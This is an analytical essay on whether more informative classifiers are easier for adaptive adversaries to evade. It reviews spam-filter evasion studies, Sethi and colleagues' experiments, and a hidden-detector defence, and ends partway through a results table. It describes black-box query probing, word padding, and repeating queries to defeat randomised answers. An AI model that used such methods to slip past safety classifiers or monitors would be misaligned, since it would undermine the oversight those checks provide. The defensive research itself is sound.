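# Does More Training Information Make a Classifier More or Less Secure Against Adaptive Adversaries?

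## What is in dispute: classifiers, probing attackers and training information

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, which in security work are usually legitimate and malicious. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, banks to catch card fraud, and AI companies to catch requests for dangerous information. A developer trains a classifier by fitting a mathematical rule to examples that people have labelled, then deploys it on inputs nobody has labelled. The people it blocks can then watch what gets through and change what they send. Researchers call someone who does this an adaptive adversary.

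In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) described such an attack, which he had run against POPFile, a statistical spam filter. He first added random words to a short spam message without feedback, and the filter let through 0.04% of the altered messages. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image whose loading shows the sender that the message arrived. This let him identify the random words in the messages that got through, and he used them to train his own filter. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

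Most researchers would respond by giving the filter more features and more examples, so that the sender has more to get right. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that a sender who probes such a filter also learns more from it, so the designer should keep some information out of the filter.

The long-standing, intuitive view is that more training information improves a classifier. Paul Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* told filter writers "don't ignore data", criticising a filter that had been trained on 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, without their headers. But Graham was concerned with accuracy on the mail that happens to arrive. Whether his advice also holds for mail that someone has designed to beat the filter is a separate question with several parts.

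### What the filter measures and what the attacker knows

A classifier works on features, meaning measured properties of the input. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, built two filters from 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Their features were the words in the subject and body plus various facts about the headers, just under 290,000 in all. Training attaches a weight to every feature. In a naive Bayes filter, one of the two kinds they built, the weight compares how often the feature turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and the filter adds the weights up:

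score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message, such as whether the word "meeting" occurs. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The decision boundary is the surface where the score equals the threshold, and an attacker evades the filter by changing a malicious message enough to move it across that boundary.

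Some features move a message much further than others, and researchers call this feature importance. Lowd and Meek rescaled their weights so that a total of −1 would get half of all blocked spam past the filter. In their naive Bayes filter, the most helpful single feature had a weight of −0.13. Their other filter was a maximum entropy model, which also adds up weights but chooses them to predict the labels directly. Its most helpful feature had a weight of −0.63, so an attacker who knows that feature already has nearly two thirds of the total and very little left to find.

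In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) separated attacks that alter the training data from attacks on the finished classifier. In their example of the first kind, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it retrains on the harmless one, it may later let the sales pitch through. Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile's finished filter without altering its training, and the dispute over training information concerns attacks of that kind. Poisoned training data still matter to the dispute in one respect, because a designer who gathers more examples from live traffic also gathers more that an attacker may have written.

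Attackers also differ in what they know. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) divides this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the final weights and any feedback the classifier gives. An attacker who has all of these can work out an evasion without sending anything to the classifier, while one who has only the feedback has to send queries, which are inputs meant to reveal how the classifier responds. Even that attacker needs some idea of the features first. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. An attacker who pads the file with code that never runs will see no effect and learn nothing. However little an attacker may know, designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography, assume that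 the attacker knows the system.

### Four meanings of "more training information"

The phrase covers at least four different things a designer might do.

One way to give a classifier more training information is to add features, as Graham wanted to do with the headers. This gives the attacker more properties to imitate, provided the new features are related to what makes an attack malicious, which they may not be. Barreno and colleagues cite work by Mahoney and Chan on a data set for testing intrusion detectors, where a detector could learn to separate attacks from normal traffic by accidental artefacts of the data. A real attacker has no reason to reproduce those artefacts, so such features add no security.

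Collecting more examples while measuring the same properties should make the weights more accurate, but it gives the attacker no new property to fake.

Examples of attacks should be treated separately from other training information because they show the designer what the opponent is currently doing. Lowd and Meek padded spam with words that their filters associated with legitimate mail, and between 63% and nearly 100% of the spam previously blocked got through, depending on the filter and the word list. After they retrained the filters on padded messages, both again blocked about as much spam as before. This was a single test, on new spam padded with words from the same kind of list. Over a longer contest, the result depends on which side adapts faster, and Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the defender.

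Finally, a model can use more of the information in the same data. Given the same messages and features, one designer may use a single feature, while another may use every feature that helps to separate the classes. Sethi and colleagues object to the second approach. In their worked example, the models all train on the same two samples, one legitimate and one malicious, but differ in how they use the available features. The example therefore gives a reason to deploy a model that relies on fewer features, but no direct reason to collect fewer messages.

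An answer that holds for one of these meanings can easily fail for another, and sometimes it fails within a single meaning. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on the same examples and features, so the filters differed only in how they were fitted. With false alarms held equal, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam. An attacker without feedback had to add 149 words to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 112 for naive Bayes. But when the attacker could query the filters, the maximum entropy filter took fewer words to beat than naive Bayes. Although two filters tested on one set of mail cannot establish a general rule, they show that accuracy and resistance to probing are different properties.

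### Three measures of security

"Secure" is also ambiguous. The simplest measure is the share of attacks that get through. It is meaningful only at a fixed rate of false alarms, since a filter that blocks all mail lets no attack through. Lowd and Meek fixed theirs at 10% of legitimate messages. The measure also depends on which attacks the tester tries. Only 0.04% of Graham-Cumming's blind messages got past POPFile, so a tester who stopped there would have called the filter excellent. Biggio and colleagues point out more generally that the standard tests reuse data from the design stage. Such tests assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an adversary has a strong incentive to make them different.

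A tester can instead ask what an attack costs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, start from the message the spammer would most like to send, written xᵃ, and charge for every departure from it:

cost(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The number aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. For instance, removing the product's name has a higher cost for a spammer than removing most other words. The filter is then measured by the lowest cost of any message it accepts. Queries also have a cost. In their good-word study, Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 query messages reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to deliver, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. A filter may therefore be safe in practice even if anyone could beat it, as long as nobody would profit from doing so.

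Sethi and colleagues care most about what happens after a successful attack. They compare the usual defences to thicker walls around a vault and ask for an alarm as well, so that the defender can notice when attacks are getting through, then retrain and block them. Biggio and Roli's history of image spam illustrates what recovery can involve. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, and defenders turned to classifiers that use low-level visual features. More examples of the old kind of spam would not have helped the text filters, so defenders had to measure something new, which takes time and money.

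These measures can conflict. A filter that accepts only close copies of legitimate mail is very hard to pass, but Sethi and colleagues' argument implies that any attack that does pass will look so legitimate that retraining cannot remove it. Another filter may fail against repeated probing but still leave the defender a chance to respond, because the probing is visible. Ten thousand strange messages to one inbox are conspicuous, and Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who tries many variants must avoid standing out by volume.

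### Targeted and indiscriminate attackers

Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of attacker the designer expects. A targeted attacker wants to get one particular input past the classifier while changing it as little as possible, whereas an indiscriminate attacker will use any input that passes.

Suppose a filter checks eleven yes-or-no features and accepts a message if at least six look legitimate. A targeted attacker whose message looks malicious on all eleven has to change six. Beating a filter with a single feature would take one change, so by this count the larger filter is six times as hard to beat. An indiscriminate attacker instead sends random combinations. Half of the possible combinations have at least six legitimate-looking values, so half of the attempts pass. Half would also pass the one-feature filter, so the ten extra features make no difference against this attacker.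 Sethi and colleagues give the argument for any number of features and object that researchers tested most robust classifiers only against the targeted attacker.

The arithmetic is right, but random combinations are an odd model of spam, because a message still has to sell something. Barreno and colleagues point out that a heavily disguised message may sell less. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) treat targeted and indiscriminate attacks as the ends of a spectrum. Graham-Cumming's attack falls between them, because he kept the spam itself but could add any words to it. How far the eleven-feature example applies to a real filter depends on how many of the filter's features an attacker can set at will without spoiling the attack.

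Biggio and Roli warn that "targeted" also has a second meaning. Some later work calls an attack targeted when it aims for a particular wrong label, such as making an image classifier report a specific animal. Spam filters and similar classifiers have only two labels, so each input has only one possible wrong label, and this second meaning doesn't distinguish one attack from another.

### The first models of an opponent who reacts

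Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that essentially all data mining methods assumed that the data do not depend on what the data miner does. Some methods handled data that drift over time, but none let the drift depend on the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game. The adversary looks for the easiest change that would get a message accepted, and makes it only if getting through is worth the effort. The designer predicts those changes and adjusts the filter's probabilities to allow for them. In their spam experiments, the adjusted filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

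This approach relied on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the adversary knows the whole model but does not suspect that the designer has anticipated the attack. Barreno and colleagues later added that if the attacker does nothing, the adjusted filter does worse because it misclassifies some messages that the ordinary filter gets right.

Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They gave their attacker one blocked message, one accepted message and the ability to send queries. This attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole decision boundary, only to find a message that the classifier accepts and that is close to the one the attacker wants to send. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, classified attacks on learning systems in a scheme that most later work adopted or extended. Biggio and Roli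 date the field of adversarial machine learning from these papers. They complain that many researchers date it from 2014, after the discovery that barely visible changes to an image can fool deep neural networks.

By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had also collected advice for designers. They recommended keeping as much of the training data as possible secret from the attacker, though they admitted that complete secrecy is seldom practical. They also suggested that a complex model may be harder for an attacker to work out, so long as it still generalises to new inputs. Sethi and colleagues later argued that this complexity works against the designer once an attacker has got through.

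## The case against informative models: they tell attackers more

Sethi and colleagues warn that "a highly informative model will lead to a highly confident attack." A classifier's designer can study the training data, but an attacker doesn't have those data and has to work backwards from the deployed classifier's answers. Sethi and colleagues call what the attacker still doesn't know after this probing "adversarial uncertainty." They think the designer partly controls it, because probing can't reveal information that the designer never put into the classifier.

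A confident attack imitates legitimate data on every feature that matters, which can make it impossible to block without also blocking legitimate data. Suppose a classifier uses two yes-or-no features, and its training data contain one legitimate example, (1, 1), and one malicious example, (0, 0). The designer deploys a rule that accepts an input if either feature equals 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all pass. If the attacker sends (1, 0), the designer can retrain the classifier to require the second feature, which blocks the attack and still admits the legitimate example. Requiring the first feature does the same for (0, 1). But if the attacker sends (1, 1), no rule that uses these two features can block the attack without also blocking the legitimate example. An attacker who picks one of the three inputs at random therefore gives the defender a two-in-three chance of being able to recover.

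Sending (1, 1) is a data nullification attack, a term Sethi and colleagues credit to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013). After such an attack, retraining on the existing features is useless, so the defender has to measure something new, as with image spam. The attack is also hard to notice, because it creates no unusual patterns for software monitoring the incoming traffic to detect.

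Sethi and colleagues generalise from this example, arguing that what an attacker can learn from queries depends on the deployed model. If the model uses every informative feature, a patient attacker can discover all of them and copy their legitimate values, producing an attack that looks legitimate. A model that uses fewer features may be easier to evade, but the attacker will probably get some of the unused features wrong. The defender can then use those features to detect the attack and retrain.

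The argument depends on the assumption that some attacker will eventually get through. Sethi and colleagues write that attacks are a question of "when and not if", so they give little credit to a defence that only delays attackers. A designer who expects delay to make attacks unprofitable has less reason to accept the argument.

### Five rules for ten features

To compare ways of designing a classifier, Sethi and colleagues extend the example to N yes-or-no features. All N features equal 1 in the legitimate example and 0 in the malicious one, so every feature is informative. The attacker sends random combinations. For each design they calculate the evasion probability, meaning the chance that a random input passes, and the "adversarial certainty", meaning the chance that an input which has passed is an exact copy of the legitimate example. Ten features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs,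 which gives these figures:

| The rule accepts an input if | Accepted inputs | Evasion probability | Adversarial certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one chosen feature equals 1 | 512 | 50% | 1/512 |
| all ten features equal 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| any of the ten features equals 1 | 1,023 | 99.9% | 1/1,023 |
| at least six of the ten equal 1 | 386 | 37.7% | 1/386 |
| all of five randomly drawn features equal 1 | 32 | 3.1% | 1/32 |

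Each rule represents a type of classifier. The one-feature rule represents models that prefer few features, such as a small decision tree. Requiring all ten features imitates a one-class classifier, which draws a tight boundary around the legitimate data and rejects everything outside it. Accepting any of the ten imitates a classifier that draws a tight boundary around the malicious data instead. The six-out-of-ten rule represents a feature-bagged ensemble, in which models trained on different subsets of the features vote. The last rule represents a defence that switches between such models at random, and its figures apply to a single draw.

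The figures for the vote differ from the published ones. Sethi and colleagues give the vote an evasion probability of 1/2 and a certainty of 1/2ᴺ⁻¹, the same as for the one-feature rule. Their formula holds when N is odd, as in the eleven-feature filter described earlier, but they state in a footnote that it holds when N is even. With ten features, 252 inputs have exactly five values on each side, and a strict majority vote rejects all of them. The error has little effect on their argument.

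Sethi and colleagues mainly criticize the all-ten rule, which many people in security regard as the safest design. It is the hardest to evade, but it leaves no way to recover from an attack that passes. They don't recommend the any-of-ten rule either, because changing a single feature defeats it. They say it could still help a defender who faces several unrelated adversaries.

### What the table measures

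Write A for the number of inputs that a rule accepts. Then

evasion probability = A / 2ᴺ

adversarial certainty = 1 / A

and the product of the two is always 1 / 2ᴺ. The number of accepted inputs therefore fixes both columns, and the number of features the rule uses has no separate effect. Three of the rules use all ten features, yet they accept 1, 386 and 1,023 inputs. The majority vote, which uses everything, ends up close to the one-feature rule. A rule that required five particular features and ignored the other five would accept 32 inputs, which makes its certainty twelve times that of the vote. So the table ranks rules by how restrictive they are. It doesn't support a conclusion about how much information a model should hold.

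The constant product is also the chance that a random input is the perfect copy, which all five rules accept. Whichever rule the designer chose, an average of one perfect copy gets through in every 1,024 random attempts. The all-ten rule accepts nothing else. If the attacker keeps sending random inputs, the all-ten rule is the best in the table, since it admits as many unrecoverable attacks as the others and no recoverable ones.

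The argument still holds because attackers may stop once something works. Against the one-feature rule, such an attacker needs about two attempts and has a 1 in 512 chance of finding the perfect copy. Against the all-ten rule, the same attacker needs about a thousand attempts and always finds it. The designer is choosing between a quick defeat that can probably be repaired and a slow one that can't. Which is worse depends on how hard it is for the attacker to make a thousand queries and how fast the defender can retrain, and neither is in the table.

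The case for a link between information and leakage is stronger if the attacker changes one feature at a time instead of guessing. Suppose the attacker starts with the malicious input of ten zeros and sets each feature to 1 in turn. Against the any-of-ten rule, all ten queries pass, so the attacker learns that every feature matters and which value looks legitimate. This rule has the lowest adversarial certainty in the table, and ten queries reveal the whole rule. Against the majority vote, fifteen well-chosen queries are enough. Against the one-feature rule, ten queries identify the feature that counts, and further queries reveal nothing about the other nine. Here the number of features a rule responds to does limit what an attacker can learn, as Sethi and colleagues claim. Real classifiers have many more features and don't treat them all alike, so how much this leakage harms security in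 practice is a separate question.

### The simulated attacker

In their experiments, Sethi and colleagues reused an attacker from *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017). The attacker is a program that is given the number, type and range of the features but nothing about the model or the training data, and each query returns only whether the classifier accepts the input. It starts from an accepted input, uses 1,000 queries to explore what else the classifier accepts, and then generates 2,000 attacks from the results. The attacks are varied because a defender could stop a single repeated attack by blacklisting it. The attack success rate is the share of the 2,000 that the classifier accepts. *Security Theater* (2018), a companion paper, defends the assumption about features by arguing that attackers can approximate them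 from published case studies or by educated guessing.

Sethi and colleagues tested this attacker on five datasets of 500 to 11,055 cases. One was synthetic, with ten informative features. The others contained mouse movements by humans and bots (the CAPTCHA data), properties of phishing and ordinary web pages, the digits 1 and 7, and the digits 0 and 8. Most of the classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which add up weighted features and choose the weights that make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. The researchers ran every experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

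These problems are small and the models are simple, even by the standards of 2018. None of the datasets has more than 46 features, far fewer than Lowd and Meek's spam filters used. A more serious limitation is that the attacker is indiscriminate and works directly on feature values, so the experiments don't test whether an attack would accomplish anything. In one of the digit tasks, for example, the malicious class is the digit 1 and the legitimate class is the digit 7, so a perfectly disguised attack would simply be a 7.

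The experiments may also understate what an attacker knows at the start. The simulated attacker found its first accepted input by random sampling, but Sethi and Kantardzic point out that a spammer could take a message from their own inbox. That spammer would start with legitimate data that has realistic values for every feature, including any that the deployed filter ignores. If adversarial uncertainty comes from not having the training data, a few hundred ordinary emails remove much of it regardless of the designer's choices.

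### Adversarial margin density

The perfect copy in the ten-feature example has no exact counterpart in numerical data, so Sethi and colleagues needed another way to tell how much an attacker had worked out. They train 50 linear SVMs on the original training data, each with a random half of the features, and let them vote on every attack that passed the deployed classifier. If the attacker imitated only some of the features, the models that rely on the others should vote against the attack. Adversarial margin density, or AMD, is the share of successful attacks on which the vote is close:

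AMD = (1/|S|) Σₓ 1[ |p(legitimate | x) − p(malicious | x)| ≤ 0.5 ]

S is the set of successful attacks, and the sum runs over every attack x in S. p is the share of the 50 votes, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A vote is close when between 13 and 37 of the 50 models call the attack legitimate. In the two-feature example, with one model for each feature, (1, 0) and (0, 1) split the vote, but (1, 1) does not. An attacker who chose among the three at random would have an expected AMD of 2/3. A high AMD is good for the defender because disagreement among the models is a warning that needs no labelled data.

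The idea came from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), also by Sethi and Kantardzic, which dealt with changes in data whether or not an attacker caused them. They reasoned that many datasets contain several groups of features, each sufficient for classification on its own. When one group changes and the others stay the same, models that use different groups start to disagree. This failed in one of their own tests, in which they shifted all the features at once. Classification error rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of close votes in the ensemble did not change. A different measure, which compares the distribution of each feature's values before and after, reacted more strongly to this shift than to any of the other three shifts they tried on the same data.

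Sethi and Kantardzic considered such shifts rare in practice and suggested that specialised detectors could catch them. But an attacker who imitates many features together has good reason to cause one. A low AMD is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the 50 models agree about an attack. A monitor of another type might still detect it.

### Tight boundaries around legitimate data

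The experiment closest to the all-ten rule compared a two-class linear SVM with a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the legitimate data alone. Sethi and colleagues reported both AMD and "data leak", the share of attacks that a separate one-class SVM, trained on the legitimate data, would classify as legitimate.

| Data | Deployed classifier | Attack success | Data leak | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
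| Synthetic, 2 features | one-class | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 2 features | two-class | 0.89 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | one-class | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | two-class | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| CAPTCHA | one-class | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 |
| CAPTCHA | two-class | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

With ten synthetic features, the one-class model stopped 96% of the attacks and the two-class model stopped 1%. Sethi and colleagues still count this result against the one-class model because it had a high leak and an AMD of zero. They say it "leaves the defender helpless once an attack starts".

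The leak figures are hard to interpret. The one-class defender and the detector that measures leaks have the same published settings, so an attack that passes one should nearly always pass the other, and a high leak for this defender is almost guaranteed. The leak should then roughly equal the attack success rate if it is measured over all attacks, or be near 1 if it is measured over only successful ones. The figures fit neither case, with a success rate of 0.04 and a leak of 0.67 on the ten-feature data, and a success rate of 0.88 and a leak of 0.23 on the CAPTCHA data. Sethi and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

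Counting attacks makes the comparison more favourable to the one-class model's tight boundary, at least in one case. Of 2,000 attacks on the ten-feature data, about 80 got past the one-class model and about 1,980 got past the two-class model. A leak of 0.10 means that roughly 200 of the attacks on the two-class model looked legitimate, so the one-class model admitted fewer imitations even if all 80 attacks that got past it were perfect ones. On the CAPTCHA data, the one-class model did worse. It kept out only 12% of attacks, and at the reported leaks around 460 attacks on it looked legitimate, against 20 on the two-class model. A restrictive classifier seems to be a bad choice mainly when attackers can easily get inside its boundary.

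The same results also show that AMD and data leak measure different things. On the ten-feature data, the two-class model's AMD of 0.28 means the voting models agreed on 72% of the successful attacks, but the leak detector classified only 10% of the attacks as legitimate. On the CAPTCHA data, the figures are 86% and 1%. Most of the attacks that count as confident under AMD were therefore still easy to distinguish from legitimate data. This is expected of linear models, which accept everything on one side of a flat boundary, including regions far from any real example. The difference matters for the remaining experiments, where Sethi and colleagues report only AMD because they couldn't train accurate one-class models on the other datasets.

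Research on images offers some independent support for the idea that better classifiers lead to more lifelike attacks. Altering an image to maximise an ordinary neural network's score for another class usually produces a grainy version of the original. Santurkar and colleagues found that when the network has been trained to resist attacks, the altered image resembles the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) built on this finding in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, which reports the same effect with randomised smoothing, another method of making a classifier robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) illustrates the contrast with two versions of one network trained on small photographs. Large alterations contained visible features of the target class when aimed at the robust version but not when aimed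 at the ordinary one.

The parallel is loose because these networks differ in how they were made robust, not in how many features they measure. The researchers also computed the alterations from the networks' internal workings, which an attacker who sees only acceptances and rejections cannot do. And the effect is not necessarily bad for a defender. If an attacker can get the label "dog" only by turning the picture into one of a dog, the classifier has arguably made no mistake.

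### Ensembles and an attacker who filters

Sethi and colleagues report that using a feature-bagged ensemble, the standard recommendation for a robust classifier, made almost no difference to how often their indiscriminate attacker succeeded. The attacker's success rate against an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs differed by only 0.01, on average, from its rate against one linear SVM that favoured few features.

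The earlier experiments by Sethi and Kantardzic gave less uniform results. On a dataset of spam emails, the same attacker succeeded 8% of the time against a single decision tree and 99% of the time against a random forest of 50 trees. They explained that the tree relied on a few key features, which the attacker missed because it spread its changes over all the features. This is the most striking result in either study in favour of a model that uses less information, but it comes from only one of ten datasets. On the other nine, success ranged from 79% to 97% against the tree and from 62% to 99% against the forest, and neither model was consistently harder to attack.

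An ensemble should at least leave a naive attacker uncertain, since there are many ways to win a vote without copying legitimate data closely. Sethi and colleagues tested this by adding a step to the attack. After exploring, the attacker trains its own ensemble on the answers it has received and keeps only the inputs on which the gap between the vote shares is at least 0.8, which requires at least 45 of 50 models to agree. It then builds its attacks from those inputs. The attacker does all of this on its own side, without extra queries.

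| Data | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered | AMD, unfiltered | AMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| CAPTCHA | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Phishing | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

AMD fell by 0.38 on average, while the attacker's success rate rose in every case. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the attacker had inferred the importance of different features from the ensemble's outputs, and that a robust ensemble therefore has the same weakness as a one-class classifier.

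Part of the fall in AMD follows from the design of the experiment. The attacker filters inputs with an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each using a random half of the features, and AMD is measured with an ensemble of the same design. The attacker discards inputs that split the first ensemble's vote, and Sethi and colleagues then count how many attacks split the second one's. But the two ensembles have different training data, so the result is still evidence of leakage. An attacker who had seen only acceptances and rejections could build an ensemble that split on largely the same inputs as one trained on the defender's own data. Whether the filtered attacks resembled legitimate data remains open, because there are no leak figures for them, and AMD and the leak figures were far apart on the unfiltered attacks.

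It's also unclear how useful the higher AMD values would have been to a defender. An AMD of 0.62 on the phishing data would be a strong sign of an attack only if legitimate web pages seldom split the vote, and Sethi and colleagues give no AMD for legitimate inputs. Other attempts to detect attacks with ensembles have had mixed results. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), a study of malware detection, cites work by Smutz and Stavrou that used an ensemble to identify evasive files as outliers. It also cites two ensemble-based detectors for deep neural networks that a later study defeated.

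Every ensemble in the table used all the available features, so the results show that an informative model leaks, but they don't show that a less informative one would leak less. Comparing the two would test the central claim most directly, but Sethi and colleagues do this only when they present their proposed remedy.

### Randomised answers

A designer who wants to keep an informative model might try to make its answers less reliable for attackers to learn from. Sethi and colleagues tested a simple version in which the probability of accepting an input equals the share of the ensemble's models that call it legitimate. If 80% of the models call an input legitimate, an ordinary vote always accepts it, while the randomised classifier accepts it four times out of five. This reduces accuracy, because the classifier also rejects legitimate inputs with that vote share one time in five.

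An attacker who trusted every answer had a success rate 22.9% lower on average. Sethi and colleagues then let the attacker send each exploratory query five times and treat it as accepted only if all five answers agreed. This raised the success rate by 16.7%, to within about 5% of the rate against an ensemble that doesn't randomise.

Repeating queries explains the recovery because an input with a vote share of p passes five times in a row with probability p⁵. That is about 3% for a share of 0.5, 33% for 0.8 and 77% for 0.95, so repetition removes most of the doubtful inputs and keeps most of the safe ones. In one respect the randomised classifier reveals more than the ordinary vote, because an attacker can estimate the share by counting its random answers, while the ordinary vote gives the same answer for a share of 0.55 as for 0.95.

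This test covered one crude scheme, and game theorists have worked out better ways to randomise. The attacker also has to send five times as many queries, which might be enough to protect a small target. Sethi and colleagues put little weight on that, or on delay in general, because a determined attacker will persist. They argue that the tight boundary, the ensemble and the random answers all leave the information in the deployed model and only make it harder to extract. Their remedy is to leave some of the informative features out of that model.

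## Withholding features to detect attacks and recover from them

Sethi and colleagues propose training the deployed model on some of the informative features and a second model on the rest. The second model examines the same traffic but never accepts or rejects anything, so an attacker can't query it. The aim is for any attacker who gets in to have copied only some of the features that make data look legitimate. They concede that this design does nothing to keep attackers out.

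In the two-feature example, (1, 1) is legitimate and (0, 0) is malicious. Suppose the designer deploys a rule that checks only the first feature. It accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and an attacker can't learn from any number of queries which of the two is legitimate. An attacker who picks one at random sends (1, 0) half of the time, and the defender can then detect the attack using the withheld feature. With a rule that accepts any example where either feature is 1, the defender would detect a random choice two-thirds of the time, but an attacker who makes enough queries can learn that both features matter and then send (1, 1) every time.

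### Withholding half of the features

To test the remedy, Sethi and colleagues removed a random half of the features from each of their five datasets and trained the usual ensemble of 50 linear SVMs on the rest. They attacked it with the stronger version of their simulated attacker, which discards inputs on which the models in its own ensemble disagree. On every dataset, at least 98% of the attacks evaded the deployed ensemble, whether it used all the features or half of them. Removing features changed the other results more. Accuracy was measured on the training data.

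| Data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half withheld | AMD, all features | AMD, half withheld | Share of attacks that also pass a model of the withheld features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.172 | 0.67 |
| CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| Phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.562 | 0.47 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.648 | 0.32 |
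| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.517 | 0.32 |

AMD, the share of successful attacks on which a monitoring ensemble's vote is close, rose on every dataset, by 0.28 on average. This result directly compares a more informative model with a less informative one, and it supports the claim that the less informative one leaks less. But the gain is smaller than the loss it was meant to repair, since AMD against the full ensemble was higher than any of these figures for the same data when the attacker did no filtering.

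Withholding features raises the error rate by about half on phishing, from 6.9% to 10.6%, and tenfold on the digits 1 and 7, from 0.5% to 5.1%. Sethi and colleagues call the effect on accuracy marginal, since it never reaches five percentage points, but the classifier makes these extra errors even when there is no attack.

The last column shows that a third to two thirds of the attacks would also get past a model built on the withheld features. That is roughly the rate expected from guessing, since an attacker who knows nothing about those features should pass a majority vote on them about half the time. The figures therefore fit the claim that queries revealed little about the withheld half. They also mean that the second model can't be relied on to catch any particular attack, only to give a statistical warning that something has changed.

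A stricter second model might catch more attacks. The objection to strict classifiers was that attackers learn too much from probing them, but attackers can't probe the second model. A stricter model would also disagree with the deployed model about more legitimate inputs, so the defender would get more false alarms.

### How Predict-Detect works

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, built the idea into a full system called Predict-Detect. The prediction model answers users, and the detection model stays hidden. In some systems, the features divide naturally between the two models, such as a login that checks both a face and a fingerprint. Otherwise, a random split may give one model most of the informative features, so Sethi and Kantardzic instead score each feature by how far apart the two classes are on it, relative to the spread within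 each class. They rank the features by this score and assign them alternately to the two models. With five features, the prediction model gets the first, third and fifth in the ranking, and the detection model gets the second and fourth. Each model receives a fixed default value in place of each feature it lacks.

Dealing features in turn often sends two that measure nearly the same thing to opposite models, because they have nearly the same score and so sit next to each other in the ranking. An attacker who copies the exposed feature then also copies the hidden one without trying. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features need a more careful split and suggest grouping them first. The defender needs two sets of features that both predict the class but are otherwise largely unrelated.

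Once the system is running, it tracks how often the two models disagree:

Dₜ = ((N − 1) / N) · Dₜ₋₁ + (1 / N) · dₜ

Here dₜ is 1 if the models disagree about input t and 0 if they agree. N was 500 in the main experiment, so D reflects mostly the last several hundred inputs. To learn what is normal, the designer trains both models on nine tenths of the training data, measures their disagreement on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. That gives a reference rate D_ref and a standard deviation σ. The system raises an alarm when

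|Dₜ − D_ref| > θσ

with θ set to 3. Only then does the defender spend money on labels. An expert labels the next 500 inputs, and if accuracy on them has fallen by more than three of its own standard deviations, the defender retrains both models on the new labels. If it hasn't, the alarm was false and the defender discards the labels.

When retraining, the defender can keep the old split, so that the hidden features stay hidden, or rank the features again and make a new split, which should give better models but exposes some formerly hidden features. Sethi and Kantardzic advise keeping the split as long as it gives acceptable accuracy. They had found no documented case of an attacker combining what several rounds reveal, but they consider it possible. If every split exposed an independent random half of the features, such an attacker would have seen about 97% of them in use after only five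 splits.

### The streaming test

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the system on simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker began mixing in probes after 1,000 inputs and launched the attack after 10,000. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | No response | Every input labelled | Older detector | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, new split |
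|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% |
| CAPTCHA | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Phishing | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% |

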